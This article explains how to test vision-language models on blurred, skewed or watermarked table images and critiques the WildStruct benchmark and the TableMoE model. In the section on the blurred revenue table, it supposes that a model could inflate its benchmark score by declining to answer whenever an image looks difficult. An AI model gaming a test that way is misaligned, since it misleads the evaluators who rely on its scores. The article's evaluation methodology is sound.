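# Testing Vision-Language Models on Degraded Table Images

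## Table images and what a robustness test measures

A vision-language model is an AI model that takes images and text as input and produces text. People use these models to extract numbers from tables that exist only as images, such as a scanned balance sheet, a phone photo of a price list or a screenshot of a spreadsheet. Developers mostly test the models on clean images, which are undamaged renderings or digital originals of tables. A robustness test measures how much of its performance a model keeps when the image quality drops but the table's content stays the same.

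### From pixels to text

Software shrinks images that exceed a vision-language model's size limit before the model processes them. Anthropic's developer guide *Coordinates and bounding boxes* gives the example of an A4 page scanned at 130 dots per inch, which measures 1,075 by 1,520 pixels. Claude models on the standard resolution tier accept at most 1,568 patches of 28 by 28 pixels per image. The page would need 2,145, so the software reduces it to 924 by 1,307 pixels. Claude models from version 4.7 onward accept up to 4,784 patches, according to Anthropic's *Vision* guide, and take the same page at full size. OpenAI uses patches of 32 by 32 pixels. At the "high" detail setting, GPT-6 Astra receives a 2,048-pixel square image at 1,600 pixels a side, while the "original" setting keeps the image at full size.

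A digit in ten-point type is about 13 pixels tall in the 130-dpi scan and about 11 after the reduction. One 28-pixel patch then covers three or four digits across and roughly a line and a half of text down, so patch borders cut through characters and rows instead of following the table's grid. The resizing is itself a mild form of damage, but it affects clean and damaged versions of a table equally, provided that both have the same pixel dimensions.

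The vision encoder, a neural network, then turns each patch into a vector, a list of numbers that represents what the patch contains. In Qwen3-VL, a family of open models from Alibaba, a small network called the merger compresses each two-by-two block of vectors into a single visual token (Qwen Team, *Qwen3-VL Technical Report*, 2025). Its patches are 16 pixels a side, so each token covers 32 by 32 pixels, and *VTCBench* (2025) gives 784 tokens for an image of 896 by 896 pixels. Qwen3-VL also passes features from three intermediate levels of the encoder into the first layers of the language model, which gives the language model a second source of fine detail.

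The language model receives the visual tokens in the same sequence as the words of the question. *A failure of Imagination* (2026) describes this for the earlier Qwen2.5-VL, which places patch vectors in the context just like word vectors. The language model then uses both to write its answer one token at a time. Anthropic and OpenAI publish far more detail about their resizing rules than about their architectures, so the Qwen outline is only a rough guide to what happens inside Claude or GPT.

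The language model must work out the grid of cells and the characters from the visual tokens, because no earlier step in this pipeline has to produce either. The vendors' warnings are consistent with this. Anthropic cautions that Claude may make mistakes on low-quality, rotated or very small images, and OpenAI lists small text and rotated text among its models' limitations.

### Why a table is harder than a paragraph

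A reader who meets a smudged word in a sentence can usually guess it from the words around it. A smudged number in a table offers much less to go on. Take an invented table of ferry passengers, in thousands:

| Route | 2023 | 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| North | 41.2 | 38.6 |
| Harbor | 17.9 | 31.5 |
| Island | 26.4 | 36.1 |

A table entry of 38.6 could be changed to 33.6 without the table looking wrong. To know what the number means, the reader also has to follow its row to "North" and its column to "2024". *Cycle-of-Thought* (2026), which proposes a method for answering questions about tables in document images, divides the task into finding the row header, finding where the column crosses that row, and transcribing the cell. A typical failure is "spatial drift", in which the model's attention shifts to a similar-looking adjacent cell.

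Finding the right cell accounts for a large share of the difficulty even on undamaged images. In *TableVision* (2026), a benchmark of tables with multi-level headers, overall accuracy rose from 59.3% to 80.0% when the researchers removed the need to search for the relevant cells. Jiang, Fan and colleagues (2026) found a similar gap in *MERIT*. They connected the vision encoder of Qwen2-VL to a Qwen3 language model and tested the pair on FinQA, a set of questions about financial reports. The pair answered 57.8% of the questions correctly from the images and 79.8% when given the correct supporting facts. The researchers then replaced the encoder with the one from MinerU 2.5, which had extra training on documents and tables. Accuracy from images rose to 72.2%, while accuracy with the facts supplied was almost unchanged at 79.6%. Since the language model was the same, the improvement probably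 came from better reading of the images. Both pairs still got about a fifth of the questions wrong when given the facts, and better image quality would not fix those errors.

Columns seem to be harder for models to identify than rows. In *ViTaB-A*, Alqurnawi, Biswas and colleagues (2026) gave four small open models a table image, a question and the correct answer, and asked them to name the cells that supported it. The models were from the Qwen3-VL, Gemma 3, Molmo2 and InternVL3.5 families, with about 4 billion parameters each. On average across models and three prompt styles, the models found the right row 61% of the time and the right column 44%. Larger models may well do better. But if a tester blurred these images and counted wrong answers, many of the errors would have nothing to do with the blur.

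### Two tasks on the same table

In table question answering, a model answers a question about a table, such as "Which route carried the most passengers in 2024?" (North). In table recognition, it transcribes the whole image into structured text, so the first data row becomes `<tr><td>North</td><td>41.2</td><td>38.6</td></tr>`. In *Multimodal Table Understanding*, Zheng, Feng and colleagues (2024) treated these as separate tasks in MMTab, a dataset they built from 14 public table collections, with transcriptions in HTML, Markdown and LaTeX. They trained their own model on recognition first and then on questions, because they thought a model should learn a table's structure and contents before it has to use them.

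The same mistake can affect the two tasks very differently. If a model misreads 38.6 as 33.6, it wrongly answers that Island was the busiest route of 2024. In a transcription, the same mistake makes one of twelve cells wrong, and a similarity score such as TEDS, which compares the transcribed table with the reference, barely changes. If the model instead misreads 17.9 as 11.9, the transcription score drops slightly but the answer is still correct, because it doesn't depend on that cell.

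Question answering can also hide a mistake. A model that reads the 2023 column instead of the 2024 column will still answer "North", because North led in both years. A better question for this table would be which of the routes with more than 35,000 passengers in 2024 carried the fewest that year, because a model reading the 2023 column would answer "North" instead of "Island".

### Clean accuracy, severity and retention

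A degradation is a change that makes a table image harder to read without changing the table's content. The usual degradations are blur, noise, watermarks and skew (rotation within the image plane). WildStruct, a 2025 set of damaged financial tables, uses several of them. Severity is the strength of a degradation, which the tester sets through a parameter. For example, *How Robust is OCR-Reasoning?* (Cheng, Wu and Chang, 2026) applies motion blur at three severities by smearing each pixel over a window of 5, 6 or 7 pixels.

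Clean accuracy is the share of questions that a model answers correctly on clean images. Retention is the model's accuracy on degraded images divided by its clean accuracy, so a model whose accuracy falls from 80% to 60% has a retention of 0.75.

Measuring robustness requires comparing a model's score on degraded images with its score on the clean originals. If a model gets 60% on blurred tables but 90% on the originals, blur is the problem. If it gets only 61% on the originals, the model is bad at tables in general, and sharper scans will not help much.

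Real scores can mislead in this way. *How Far Is Document Parsing from Solved?* (2026) introduces PureDocBench, a benchmark of 1,475 document pages in three versions each: a clean rendering, a digitally damaged copy and a "real" copy that has passed through a phone camera or a screenshot with social-media compression. Three models released between February and September 2026 come out almost level on the real copies:

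| Model | Clean | Real | Points lost | Real ÷ clean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TeleOCR | 87.16 | 69.08 | 18.08 | 0.79 |
| WeVisDoc-4B | 79.59 | 69.14 | 10.45 | 0.87 |
| Qwen3.5-122B-A10B | 76.14 | 69.85 | 6.29 | 0.92 |

These scores, out of 100, combine text, formulas and tables over whole pages, so they don't show how the three models would rank on tables alone. The models are less than a point apart on the real copies, but TeleOCR loses nearly three times as much as Qwen3.5 from clean files to real copies. A buyer with mostly clean files should therefore prefer TeleOCR, though someone who looked only at the "real" column would have no reason to.

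Retention has the opposite weakness, because a model can keep nearly all of its accuracy on clean images and still get most answers wrong. On their subset of charts, geometry diagrams and tables, Cheng and colleagues tested a two-stage system in which PaddleOCR-VL-1.5 extracts the text and GPT-5.1 answers from it. This system had the highest retention in the subset, 0.982, but its clean accuracy was only 26.36%. Qwen3-VL-8B-Thinking had a retention of 0.892 and a clean accuracy of 78.18%. These figures imply that the two-stage system answers about 26% of questions correctly on damaged images and Qwen3-VL-8B-Thinking about 70%. Most people would choose Qwen despite its lower retention, so a test should report accuracy as well as retention.

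Both comparisons rely on a paired design, in which each degraded image has a clean counterpart with the same question and answer. Without pairing, a lower score on blurred images might only mean that their tables were longer or their questions harder. Pairing also lets the tester see which answers changed. A model that gets 80 of 100 questions right on clean images and 72 on blurred ones may have missed eight that it had answered correctly before, or it may have missed fifteen and got seven others right. The second pattern suggests that many of its answers were unstable to begin with.

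Models sometimes score higher on degraded images than on clean ones. On PureDocBench, Gemini 3.1 Pro (February 2026) scored 70.04 on the clean pages and 71.98 on the real copies. Photographing a page is unlikely to make it easier to read, so the model may have lost points on the clean versions for a reason unrelated to legibility, such as the format of its output.

Some developers now report the clean-to-real loss for their own products. The *OvisOCR3 Technical Report* (2026) reports a loss of 7.84 points on PureDocBench for OvisOCR3, compared with 15.04 for OvisOCR2.

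### From photographs to digits

The usual template for such tests comes from object recognition. *Benchmarking Neural Network Robustness to Common Corruptions and Perturbations* (Hendrycks and Dietterich, 2019) introduced ImageNet-C, which applies 15 kinds of corruption, at five severities each, to the validation photographs of ImageNet, a standard collection for testing whether a network can name the object in a picture. The corruptions include several types of noise and blur, as well as snow, fog and JPEG compression. Document researchers had been generating artificially degraded characters since the early 1990s, and vision researchers had run their own studies of blur and noise. ImageNet-C gave everyone the same fixed set, which made it harder for researchers to pick the corruptions that suited their own networks.

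Hendrycks and Dietterich first measured each network's error on clean images. It fell from 43.5% for AlexNet, a network from 2012, to 23.9% for the later ResNet-50. Error on corrupted images also fell, to 76.7 on a scale that sets AlexNet at 100. But when they subtracted each network's clean error from its error on corrupted images, ResNet-50 did slightly worse than AlexNet. Its lower error on corrupted photographs came from being better at naming objects in general, rather than from greater robustness.

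The same template applies to tables, but degradation affects text differently from objects. A dog in fog is still recognizable because thousands of pixels support the same label. A digit consists of a few strokes, so a blur that closes the gaps in a 3 turns it into an 8, another valid digit. Cheng and colleagues call such misreadings "discrete symbolic errors" and argue that later reasoning steps amplify them.

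*TableVista* (Yang, Shang et al., 2026) describes a case in which GPT-5.4 had to compare a figure for men with one for women, then look up another value for the group with the lower figure. On the clean image, it read 15.2 for men and 11.8 for women, chose women and correctly returned 22.9. On a simulated phone photo of the same table, it misread 11.8 as 15.8, chose men and returned 16.3, a number from the wrong cell. The model had kept to the right rows and its written reasoning was consistent, so a user reading that reasoning would have found nothing wrong. This is a single case, and losing track of rows and columns is a more common failure than misreading a digit, but it shows that one misread digit can be enough to produce a wrong answer.

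Corruptions that work well for photographs may also work poorly for text. Cheng and colleagues ran a pilot with six models and 100 questions about text-rich images. They adjusted 18 kinds of corruption until each changed the images by a similar amount on a standard measure of visual similarity. On average, the models lost 4% of their clean accuracy under fog and 46% under pixelation. The researchers dropped pixelation from the final benchmark because it made characters unrecognizable at moderate severity. A table test should likewise exclude images in which a careful person can no longer read the digit that the answer depends on, because errors on those images don't measure the model's ability and correct answers are probably guesses.

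## WildStruct: financial table tests with blur, skew, watermarks and nested cells

WildStruct is a suite of four benchmarks that test how well vision-language models answer questions about damaged or awkwardly laid-out table images. *TableMoE* (Zhang, Chen and Zhang, 2025) released it in June 2025 together with a model of the same name. The term "WildStruct" covers problems with image quality, such as blur, skew and watermarks, and problems with the table itself, such as missing headers, formulas inside cells, and nested cells. Nested cells are cells arranged in levels, as under multi-level headers or in a small table inside a cell.

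### Where the tables and questions come from

| Benchmark | Source of the questions | Language | Test items |
|---|---|---|---|
| WMMFinQA | FinQA, on company financial reports | English | 1,147 |
| WMMTatQA | TAT-QA, on financial tables with accompanying text | English | 1,663 |
| WMMTabDialog | New dialogues about tax and accounting | Chinese | 231 |
| WMMFinanceMath | FinanceMath, on problems that require financial knowledge | English | 1,000 |

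The public datasets FinQA, TAT-QA and FinanceMath supply their tables as text, so the researchers had to make the images themselves. For WMMFinQA and WMMTatQA, they wrote style sheets that imitate real software, with striped rows, menus and checkboxes, and rendered the tables in an automated browser. They cropped some tables, watermarked others, and added skew and blur. WMMFinQA has five styles of damage: incomplete headers or characters, skew, blur, watermarks, and combinations of these.

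Zhang and colleagues don't give the blur widths, rotation angles or watermark opacities, so another team couldn't recreate the same damage from the paper. Readers also can't tell how severe the damage was when they interpret a score.

WMMTabDialog starts from real images, such as screenshots of bookkeeping software. Three certified tax professionals wrote and checked the samples, and kept only those that were specific to the field, logically sound, complete and answerable. Some of the images are blurred, skewed or watermarked. Others are legible but have checkboxes inside cells or a table nested in a larger one.

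One legible example is a Chinese accounting voucher that gives each digit of an amount its own narrow column, under headings that run from tens of billions of yuan down to hundredths of a yuan. Asked for the total, which is 178,239.99 yuan, GPT-4o answered 178,823,999 yuan, about a thousand times too much. It got some digits wrong, but the larger error came from misreading which columns stood for fractions of a yuan, and a sharper image might not have prevented that.

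A test of image quality should separate crops that remove a useful label from damage that makes a label hard to read. In another example, a screenshot lists a car's price as $52,880, the tax rate as 7.5% and the tax as $3,966, and includes a row labeled "Price with Tax Included". GPT-4 Turbo and GPT-4o both calculated the car's monthly depreciation correctly, at $1,068.62, from the full screenshot. When the researchers cropped out that row, both models read the price correctly but assumed that it already included tax, and got $988.47 and $993.12. A careful reader could still work out that the price excludes tax, because $3,966 is exactly 7.5% of $52,880.

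### TableMoE

TableMoE is a vision-language model with four connectors, small networks that pass features from the vision encoder to the language model. One is general, and Zhang and colleagues trained the other three to convert table images into HTML, JSON (a structured data format) and plotting code. A classifier predicts the role of each visual token, such as header, data or formula. A learned mapping from roles to connectors, which the researchers call the symbolic graph, then sets each connector's weight. The weights become more even as the classifier's uncertainty increases. The researchers built versions on two language models of 7 and 8 billion parameters. They tested chain-of-thought, in which the model reasons in words, and program-of-thought, in which it writes a short program that calculates the answer.

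### Scoring and results

Zhang and colleagues counted a numerical answer as correct if it was within 0.5% of the reference. They scored textual answers with SBERT, a model that measures how similar two texts are in meaning. They averaged all results over three runs and checked 10% of the predictions by hand.

The 0.5% tolerance allows for rounding, but it also counts some misreadings as correct. In a WMMTatQA example, GPT-4o misread a 2019 revenue of 199,991 million yuan as 199,391 million. This 0.3% error would have been within the tolerance if the question had asked only for the 2019 figure. But the question asked for the change since 2018, so the misreading led to an answer of 22,745 instead of 23,345, an error of 2.6%.

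The main results cover three of the four benchmarks:

| | WMMTabDialog | WMMFinQA | WMMTatQA | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human experts | 87.44 | 85.96 | 90.98 | 88.13 |
| TableMoE, program-of-thought (2025) | 72.25 | 81.98 | 86.94 | 80.31 |
| GPT-4o (August 2024) | 63.10 | 77.16 | 84.97 | 75.08 |
| GPT-4 Turbo (April 2024) | 40.39 | 73.93 | 83.94 | 66.09 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-72B (2025) | 36.94 | 75.41 | 81.78 | 64.71 |
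| Table-LLaVA 7B (2024) | 13.02 | 15.40 | 10.26 | 12.89 |
| TabPedia 7B (2024) | 4.69 | 8.87 | 5.76 | 6.44 |

TableMoE's three scores average 80.39, so the reported average is slightly off, but the error is too small to matter. The averaging method matters more because it gives WMMTabDialog's 231 items the same total weight as WMMTatQA's 1,663. If every item counts equally, TableMoE scores about 84.0, GPT-4o 80.4 and Qwen2.5-VL-72B 76.0. TableMoE's lead over GPT-4o then shrinks from 5.2 points to 3.6, and GPT-4o's lead over Qwen shrinks from 10.4 to 4.4. On the two English benchmarks, GPT-4o, GPT-4 Turbo and Qwen are within about three points of each other.

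The paper's abstract reports an improvement of "up to 9.2%", which is the gap between TableMoE and GPT-4o on WMMTabDialog, or about 21 items. The test set is small enough that a score near 70% has a margin of error of roughly six points in either direction, so the size of the gap is quite uncertain.

### The blurred revenue table

In one WMMTatQA example, three models saw a heavily blurred table of a company's revenue for fiscal years 2015 to 2019 and had to identify the years with revenue below $500 million. In the sharp original, the answer is 2015 ($282.4 million) and 2016 ($383.9 million). Qwen2.5-VL-72B answered 2019 and 2020, with revenues of $483,600 and $467,475 (the table's figures are in thousands). The table has no column for 2020, and the true figure for 2019 is $589.5 million. GPT-4o (November 2024 version) and TableMoE both replied that the table was too blurred and asked for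 a clearer image or the underlying data.

For anyone extracting figures from scans, a request for a better scan is much more useful than two invented numbers. Zhang and colleagues marked both requests as correct. But under the paper's stated scoring rule, both should count as wrong, because neither matches the reference answer, "2016, 2015". The researchers don't report how often each model declined to answer, or whether such replies earned credit in the main results. If those replies did earn credit, a model could raise its score by declining whenever an image looked difficult, even if a person could read it. It would be fairer to put unreadable images in a separate set, where the reference answer is to ask for a clearer image.

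The researchers attribute TableMoE's caution to its routing. They say blur makes the classifier uncertain, and the model then relies on its general connector. But at maximum uncertainty, their formula gives all four connectors equal weight. GPT-4o, which doesn't use TableMoE's routing, also asked for a clearer image, so this example is weak evidence that the routing explains the behavior.

### Whether the suite can measure a loss

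None of the models in the results table has a matching score on clean versions of those three benchmarks, so their retention there is unknown. WMMFinanceMath is the only part of the suite with a paired design. The researchers rendered the FinanceMath tables once as plain images and once with synthetic damage, while leaving the data unchanged. They report both scores for three models, all of them small models specialized in tables. The scores below cover only the questions that come with a table image:

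| Model | Plain images | Damaged images | Retention |
|---|---|---|---|
| TabPedia 7B | 4.47% | 3.72% | 0.83 |
| Table-LLaVA 7B | 5.96% | 4.71% | 0.79 |
| Table-LLaVA 13B | 3.17% | 2.46% | 0.78 |

The models lost 17% to 22% of their plain-image accuracy, which Zhang and colleagues call substantial and treat as evidence of fragile vision encoders. But judging by the reported averages, only about 403 of the 1,000 questions include a table image, so TabPedia went from about 18 correct answers to 15, and Table-LLaVA 7B from about 24 to 19. These differences are too small to support a conclusion about the effect of image damage, and all three models were already failing on the plain images. The paper has no WMMFinanceMath score for TableMoE or GPT-4o, the two models whose retained accuracy would be most interesting.

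A tester could still get a useful measurement from the suite by rendering clean images of the FinQA and TAT-QA tables, which are public, and running a model on both versions. The clean images should have the same layout and pixel dimensions as the damaged ones, and the tester should set aside tables with cropped content. This is harder for WMMTabDialog because its images come from real use and mostly have no clean original.

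### Why TableMoE's lead is hard to interpret

Zhang and colleagues fine-tuned TableMoE, but not GPT-4o, on 6,251 WMMFinQA training examples and 2,201 WMMTatQA dialogues with 13,215 turns. The training images have the same kinds of damage as the test images, so TableMoE's scores on those two benchmarks partly reflect this training and are not directly comparable with GPT-4o's.

The practice may also have taught TableMoE the habits of the people who wrote the answer keys. One WMMFinQA question asks how much a company spent on repurchasing its shares in 2013. According to the table, the company bought back 65,516,126 shares at an average price of $18.80, for a total of about $1,232 million. GPT-4o gave this answer, and the researchers marked it wrong. The reference answer is $809.7 million, which is the price multiplied by the 43,071,613 shares the company was still authorized to buy at the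 end of the year. TableMoE made the same error and got credit. A single question can't show how common errors in the key are, but they could also help explain why human experts scored only 85.96 on WMMFinQA.

WMMTabDialog is better evidence for TableMoE, because the researchers kept it out of training and TableMoE's lead is largest there. But the training data included 30,000 Chinese samples from TabRecSet, a collection of real-world tables that includes scanned and distorted ones. The researchers credit Chinese and English tables of this kind with improving results on WMMTabDialog, so the lead may come as much from the data as from the four connectors.

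To separate the two, a tester would fine-tune an ordinary model on the same data and compare it with TableMoE on the damaged images. Zhang and colleagues say they did this with Qwen2.5-VL-7B and TableMoE still did better, but they give no WildStruct scores for the comparison. They do give scores on plain FinanceMath images, where adding TableMoE to Qwen2.5-VL-7B raised accuracy from 8.93% to 17.23%. But accuracy rose more on the questions without a table image, from 38.02% to 51.20%. Connectors that process images shouldn't help much when there is no image, so at least some of the improvement probably has another cause. The TableMoE version had also trained on table data that the ordinary version had not.

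The researchers also removed parts of TableMoE one at a time and measured the effect on WMMFinQA, but the paper gives two different figures for the same changes. The loss from removing the symbolic graph is 5.37 points in the results table and 3.7 in the text. The table subtracts the reduced model's score, 76.61, from the full model's WMMFinQA score of 81.98, while the text seems to subtract it from 80.31, the average over three benchmarks. Most of the other pairs of figures also differ by 1.67 points. The table's figures are the right ones to use because they compare scores on the same benchmark.

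With all four connectors removed, the model still scored 63.51 on WMMFinQA. The researchers describe this version as the language model alone but don't explain how it received the table. If it had no access to the image, most of the questions would be answerable without reading the table, and the benchmark would be a poor test of vision. Running a model on the questions without the images would settle this.

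The paper also shows signs of careless checking. In one WMMTabDialog example, the correct total is 117.05 yuan, but the answer shown for TableMoE is 178,239.99 yuan, with a tick beside it. The same answer appears in the preceding example, so the researchers probably pasted in the wrong text. The error is a reason to check the answer keys before using the suite, though it doesn't show that the main scores are wrong.

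### Later benchmarks

No later paper appears to have scored models on WildStruct, so its results stop at models from 2024 and 2025. TableVista, a May 2026 benchmark by Yang and colleagues, cites TableMoE as a method but leaves WildStruct out of its comparison of existing benchmarks. TableVista presents each of its 3,000 questions in ten visual versions, a pairing that WildStruct mostly lacks.

*WildTableBench* (2026) takes the same approach as WMMTabDialog on a larger scale. It pairs 402 table images from online forums and websites with 928 questions that annotators wrote and verified by hand. Only one of the 21 models tested got more than half of the questions right, and the others scored between 4.1% and 49.9%. These scores are far below those on WMMFinQA and WMMTatQA, even though many of the models are newer. Images found online rarely come with a clean original, so testers can't calculate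 retention here either.

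## Choosing clean tables and keeping the answers valid

To measure retention, a tester needs clean images and a correct answer to every question. The tester can render tables from HTML or LaTeX source, keep original page images, or reuse an existing visual benchmark. The tester must then check that a model can't answer the questions without the image and that a person can still answer them from the damaged image.

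### Rendered tables, original images or an existing benchmark

Rendering tables from text gives the tester the most control, because a script can calculate the answers, list the evidence cells (the cells that an answer depends on) and draw the same table in any font or size. HTML works well for tables like those on websites and in office software, and LaTeX for the ruled tables in scientific papers. Zheng and colleagues rendered the MMTab images from text in three styles, with varied fonts and cell colors: 70.8% look like web pages, 19.4% like Excel sheets and 9.8% like Markdown tables.

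Alonso, Miranda and colleagues (2025) argue in *TABLET* that rendering discards details of real tables, such as background colors, embedded pictures and subtle ruling lines. Their dataset has 2 million table images, and 88% of them keep their original appearance. Most come from Wikipedia, where articles keep changing, so the researchers worked out when the creators of each source dataset had copied its tables, in some cases by asking them, and retrieved the articles from that time. They took a screenshot of the table that best matched the dataset's text. If no table reached a similarity of 0.7, they rendered the text instead.

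Qwen2.5-VL-7B (2025) did worse on the original images than on rendered versions. It scored 59.4% versus 70.4% on TabFact, which asks whether statements about Wikipedia tables are true, and 50.8% versus 57.7% on WikiTableQuestions. The size of the gap is uncertain, because elsewhere the paper reports 73.9% for the same model on TabFact. A similarity of 0.7 also allows screenshots whose values differ from the dataset's. The reference answer may then be wrong for the image, which could explain some of the drop. Testers who use original images should require the evidence cells to match the dataset exactly.

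Reusing a visual benchmark is the quickest option. Cheng and colleagues took their 100 table questions from TableVQA-Bench. The tester gets finished questions and often published scores on the clean images, but also any mistakes in the answer key, such as the one for the share-repurchase question in WMMFinQA. Photographed sets inherit their annotations in the same way. Some benchmarks also lack the tables' text, a complaint Alonso and colleagues make about MMTab. Without it, a script can't locate the evidence cells or change a value.

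For most purposes, rendered tables should make up the main set, with a smaller group of original images as a check. If blur lowers a model's score by 10 points on the rendered tables and 25 on the originals, the main result doesn't apply to real documents.

### Variety and near-duplicates

Using one font and one layout makes it easy to isolate the effect of damage. In *Quantifying the Effects of Image Degradation on LVLM Benchmark Results Systematically*, Urbanski and Peters (2025) used 720 pages based on SAT exams, all in the same font and at 2,550 by 3,300 pixels. They made 21 damaged versions of each page, with seven levels each of blur, perspective tilt, and noise combined with darkening. Including the clean pages, they had 15,840 images. They had rejected a design that gave each page a random mixture of damage, because differences in question difficulty made the results inconclusive.

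The tables can differ from one another as long as every table goes through every condition. The main things to vary are domain, language, table size and font, and the tester should vary them independently. If all the large tables are financial and all the small ones are about sports, the tester can't tell whether size or domain affects the results. Four domains, two languages, three sizes and two fonts make 48 combinations, so five tables for each would give a set of 240.

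Font size needs particular care because a blur that barely affects digits 30 pixels tall can make 10-pixel digits illegible. Language affects numbers as well as words. For example, "1.234" is slightly more than one in English but more than a thousand in German.

Cheng and colleagues removed near-duplicates using perceptual hashes, short codes that summarize an image's coarse pattern of light and dark. They counted two images as near-duplicates if their codes differed by less than 5. This works less well for rendered tables, because different tables may have similar codes if they share a style, and the same table may have quite different codes when rendered in two styles. Comparing the text of the cells is more reliable.

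### Questions that don't need the image

The usual check is to run several models on the questions alone. When Cheng and colleagues did this with GPT-5.4, it answered about 17% correctly. Many of those questions included all the necessary numbers. After excluding such cases, the researchers suspected the model had seen the answer before for 10% of their document and scene-text questions and about 5% of those on charts, geometry diagrams and tables.

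The number of questions flagged as answerable without the image depends heavily on the flagging rule. In *Teaching Vision-Language Models to Decline* (2026), at least one of five models correctly answered 2,190 of 4,751 questions (46%) without the image. But if five models guess independently on a question with four options, at least one will be right 76% of the time. *DatBench* (2026), which runs 27 models without images, accounts for this by setting higher thresholds for multiple-choice questions. The check can also miss questions that are answerable without the image. In *Teaching Vision-Language Models to Decline*, GPT-5.5 returned an empty reply in 79% of the no-image cases, which doesn't show that those questions need their images.

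Most table questions ask for a specific number, which is hard to guess, so a single correct answer without the image is good reason to inspect the question. Yes-or-no questions are easier to guess, so they need more than one correct answer to raise the same suspicion. The prompt can also reveal too much. Alonso and colleagues found that models could do several tasks no matter which table they were given, if the prompt named the values of the highlighted cells. They solved this by highlighting the cells in the image instead.

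### Contamination and rewording

Contamination, the presence of test material in a model's training data, is a serious risk for public table datasets, many of which come from Wikipedia. Alonso and colleagues acknowledge that it may affect theirs. *The Illusion of Generalization in Tabular Language Models* (2026) cites earlier evidence that GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 had memorized many popular tabular datasets word for word. According to *When Large Language Models Know the Table* (2025), existing memorization tests miss contamination in smaller and open models.

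Contamination makes a model look more robust than it is, because blur doesn't affect memorized answers. Suppose a model answers 80 of 100 questions correctly on clean images, 60 by reading the table and 20 from memory. If blur makes it fail half of the 60, it still answers 50 correctly. Its retention is 50/80, or about 0.63, although it can read only half of what it could before.

Rewording the questions does not reliably help. In *The Emperor's New Clothes in Benchmarking?*, Sun, Wang and colleagues (2025) deliberately trained ten language models on the questions of five text benchmarks. They tried 20 ways of changing the questions and checked whether each model got the same changed questions right and wrong as it had before the training. No method did significantly better on all five benchmarks than leaving the questions unchanged.

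The benchmark most like table question answering was RepliQA, which asks about invented documents. After heavy training, the models' results were the same as before on 60% of the unchanged questions and 69% of those reworded with synonyms. Translating the questions into Chinese raised the match to 96%, but in a table test it would also make the score depend on how well the model reads Chinese. Heavier rewriting can make the original answer wrong, as happened when one method added "In the United States" to a question about the voting age.

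These results also cast doubt on the approach of *The Mighty ToRR* (2025), a table-reasoning benchmark that presents each example in 35 prompt formats. Its developers expect memorized answers to depend on exact wording, though they don't rule out contamination.

Changing the table's values is a better defense. *The Table Says Otherwise* (2026) pairs each original database with a counterfactual version whose values conflict with what a language model may have learned in training. A model that gives the original value for the counterfactual version is relying on memory. The test uses no images, but the method works just as well for rendered tables. The tester changes some numbers, recalculates any totals that depend on them, and renders the table again. If a model does much better on the original clean tables than on the altered ones, memory is probably inflating its score.

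### Can a person still read the evidence?

Severe damage can make a question unanswerable, and a model may then guess. *When Low CER is Not Enough* (2026), a study of historical Uruguayan documents, warns that models' reliance on language patterns can become a liability when the text is badly degraded.

To check that the answer can still be found in the degraded image, the tester should have two people type the evidence cells and their headers from it. Neither should have seen the clean version, because someone who knows the value is 38.6 is much more likely to read a smudge as 38.6. For the same reason, typing the value is a better test than rating its legibility. Both people need to see the whole table, since they may be able to work out a hidden cell from a total.

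| Result | Decision | Correct answer |
|---|---|---|
| Both readers type all the evidence correctly | Keep the image | The original answer |
| One reader fails, both misread a digit the same way, or a needed label is cut off | Regenerate the image and check it again | The original answer, if the new image passes |
| Neither reader can make out or work out the evidence | Relabel the image as unreadable | Abstention: the model should say that it can't read the answer |

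A new random seed, the number that fixes the software's random choices, may move a watermark off a digit. It won't help with ordinary blur, which isn't random, so the tester has to lower the severity instead. Repeated regeneration makes a condition look milder than it is, because only the images that happened to stay legible are kept. It is sensible to allow two or three attempts, drop the image if it still fails, and report how many images were replaced at each severity.

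The human check can follow the one in *Sorry Robot, Happy Human* (2026). Ten people typed what they could read in 300 images, with two people assigned to each image. Each image contained two layers of text. People read 99.7% of the text in the contour layer at 512 by 512 pixels, but none of it at 64 by 64. Readers in a table test should therefore see each image at the size the model receives.

With 240 tables and 15 conditions, two readers who each spend a minute per image would need 120 hours in total to check every image. The tester can save time by starting with the highest severity of each type of damage. If both readers succeed on those images, they only need to check a sample of the milder versions.

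Using models as the readers would be cheaper but circular. He, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Seeing is Believing?*, tested models on damaged identity cards, receipts and invoices. Their training method sorts characters into three groups: clear, damaged but recognizable to a person, and unrecognizable. The model should leave unrecognizable characters blank. The researchers checked which characters in the test images were still visible by showing crops to models including GPT and Qwen2.5-VL-72B. But Qwen2.5-VL-72B averaged only 21.5 out of 100 on the finished benchmark, and GPT-4o averaged 30.2. Judging a single crop is easier than reading a document, but these scores are a reason to have people confirm the labels.

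### Testing abstention

In the separate set of unreadable images, the damage alone shouldn't reveal whether a question is answerable. TUBench, an earlier benchmark, made table questions unanswerable by blanking out cells. *From Knowing to Abstaining* (He and Chen, 2026) showed that a small classifier could identify the unanswerable cases with over 99% accuracy from the image alone. To avoid this, the tester can ask two questions about the same damaged table, one that depends on a legible cell and one on an illegible cell.

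The prompt also has a large effect on whether models decline to answer. He and Chen tested eight open and three closed models on questions about photographs. When asked only the question, the open models declined to answer 11.4% of the unanswerable ones and the closed models 16.3%. When asked whether the question was answerable, the open models correctly said no for 78.0% of the unanswerable ones and the closed models for 94.9%, but the closed models also rejected nearly a third of the answerable questions. A table test should give the same permission to abstain with every image, readable or not, so that it detects both guessing and needless refusals.

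### Why people should take the test too

People make mistakes on damaged tables even when the digits are legible. If people's accuracy falls from 95% on clean images to 80% on degraded ones, and a model's falls from 90% to 60%, part of the model's loss probably comes from difficulties that any reader would have. The two people who checked legibility can't provide the human baseline, because the set keeps only images that they read correctly. Other people should answer the questions, and nobody should see both versions of the same table.

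Urbanski and Peters give no human scores, which makes one of their results hard to interpret. They describe text at their strongest blur as practically illegible to the human eye, yet Gemini 1.5 Pro (2024) was about as accurate on those pages as two smaller models were on the unblurred ones. It may have read text that people couldn't, but guessing and memory could also have helped, because 636 of the 720 questions were multiple choice and all of them came from public exams. Cheng and colleagues don't give human scores on their degraded images either.

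### From source table to record

For the earlier ferry example, the tester writes the table in HTML, with the note "passengers, thousands", and renders a clean image. The question is again which route was the least busy of those above 35,000 passengers in 2024. A script excludes Harbor (31.5), compares North (38.6) with Island (36.1) and returns Island.

All three figures are evidence, although the answer names only one route. If a watermark hid Harbor's figure, a reader couldn't rule out that it was 35.4, which would make Harbor the answer.

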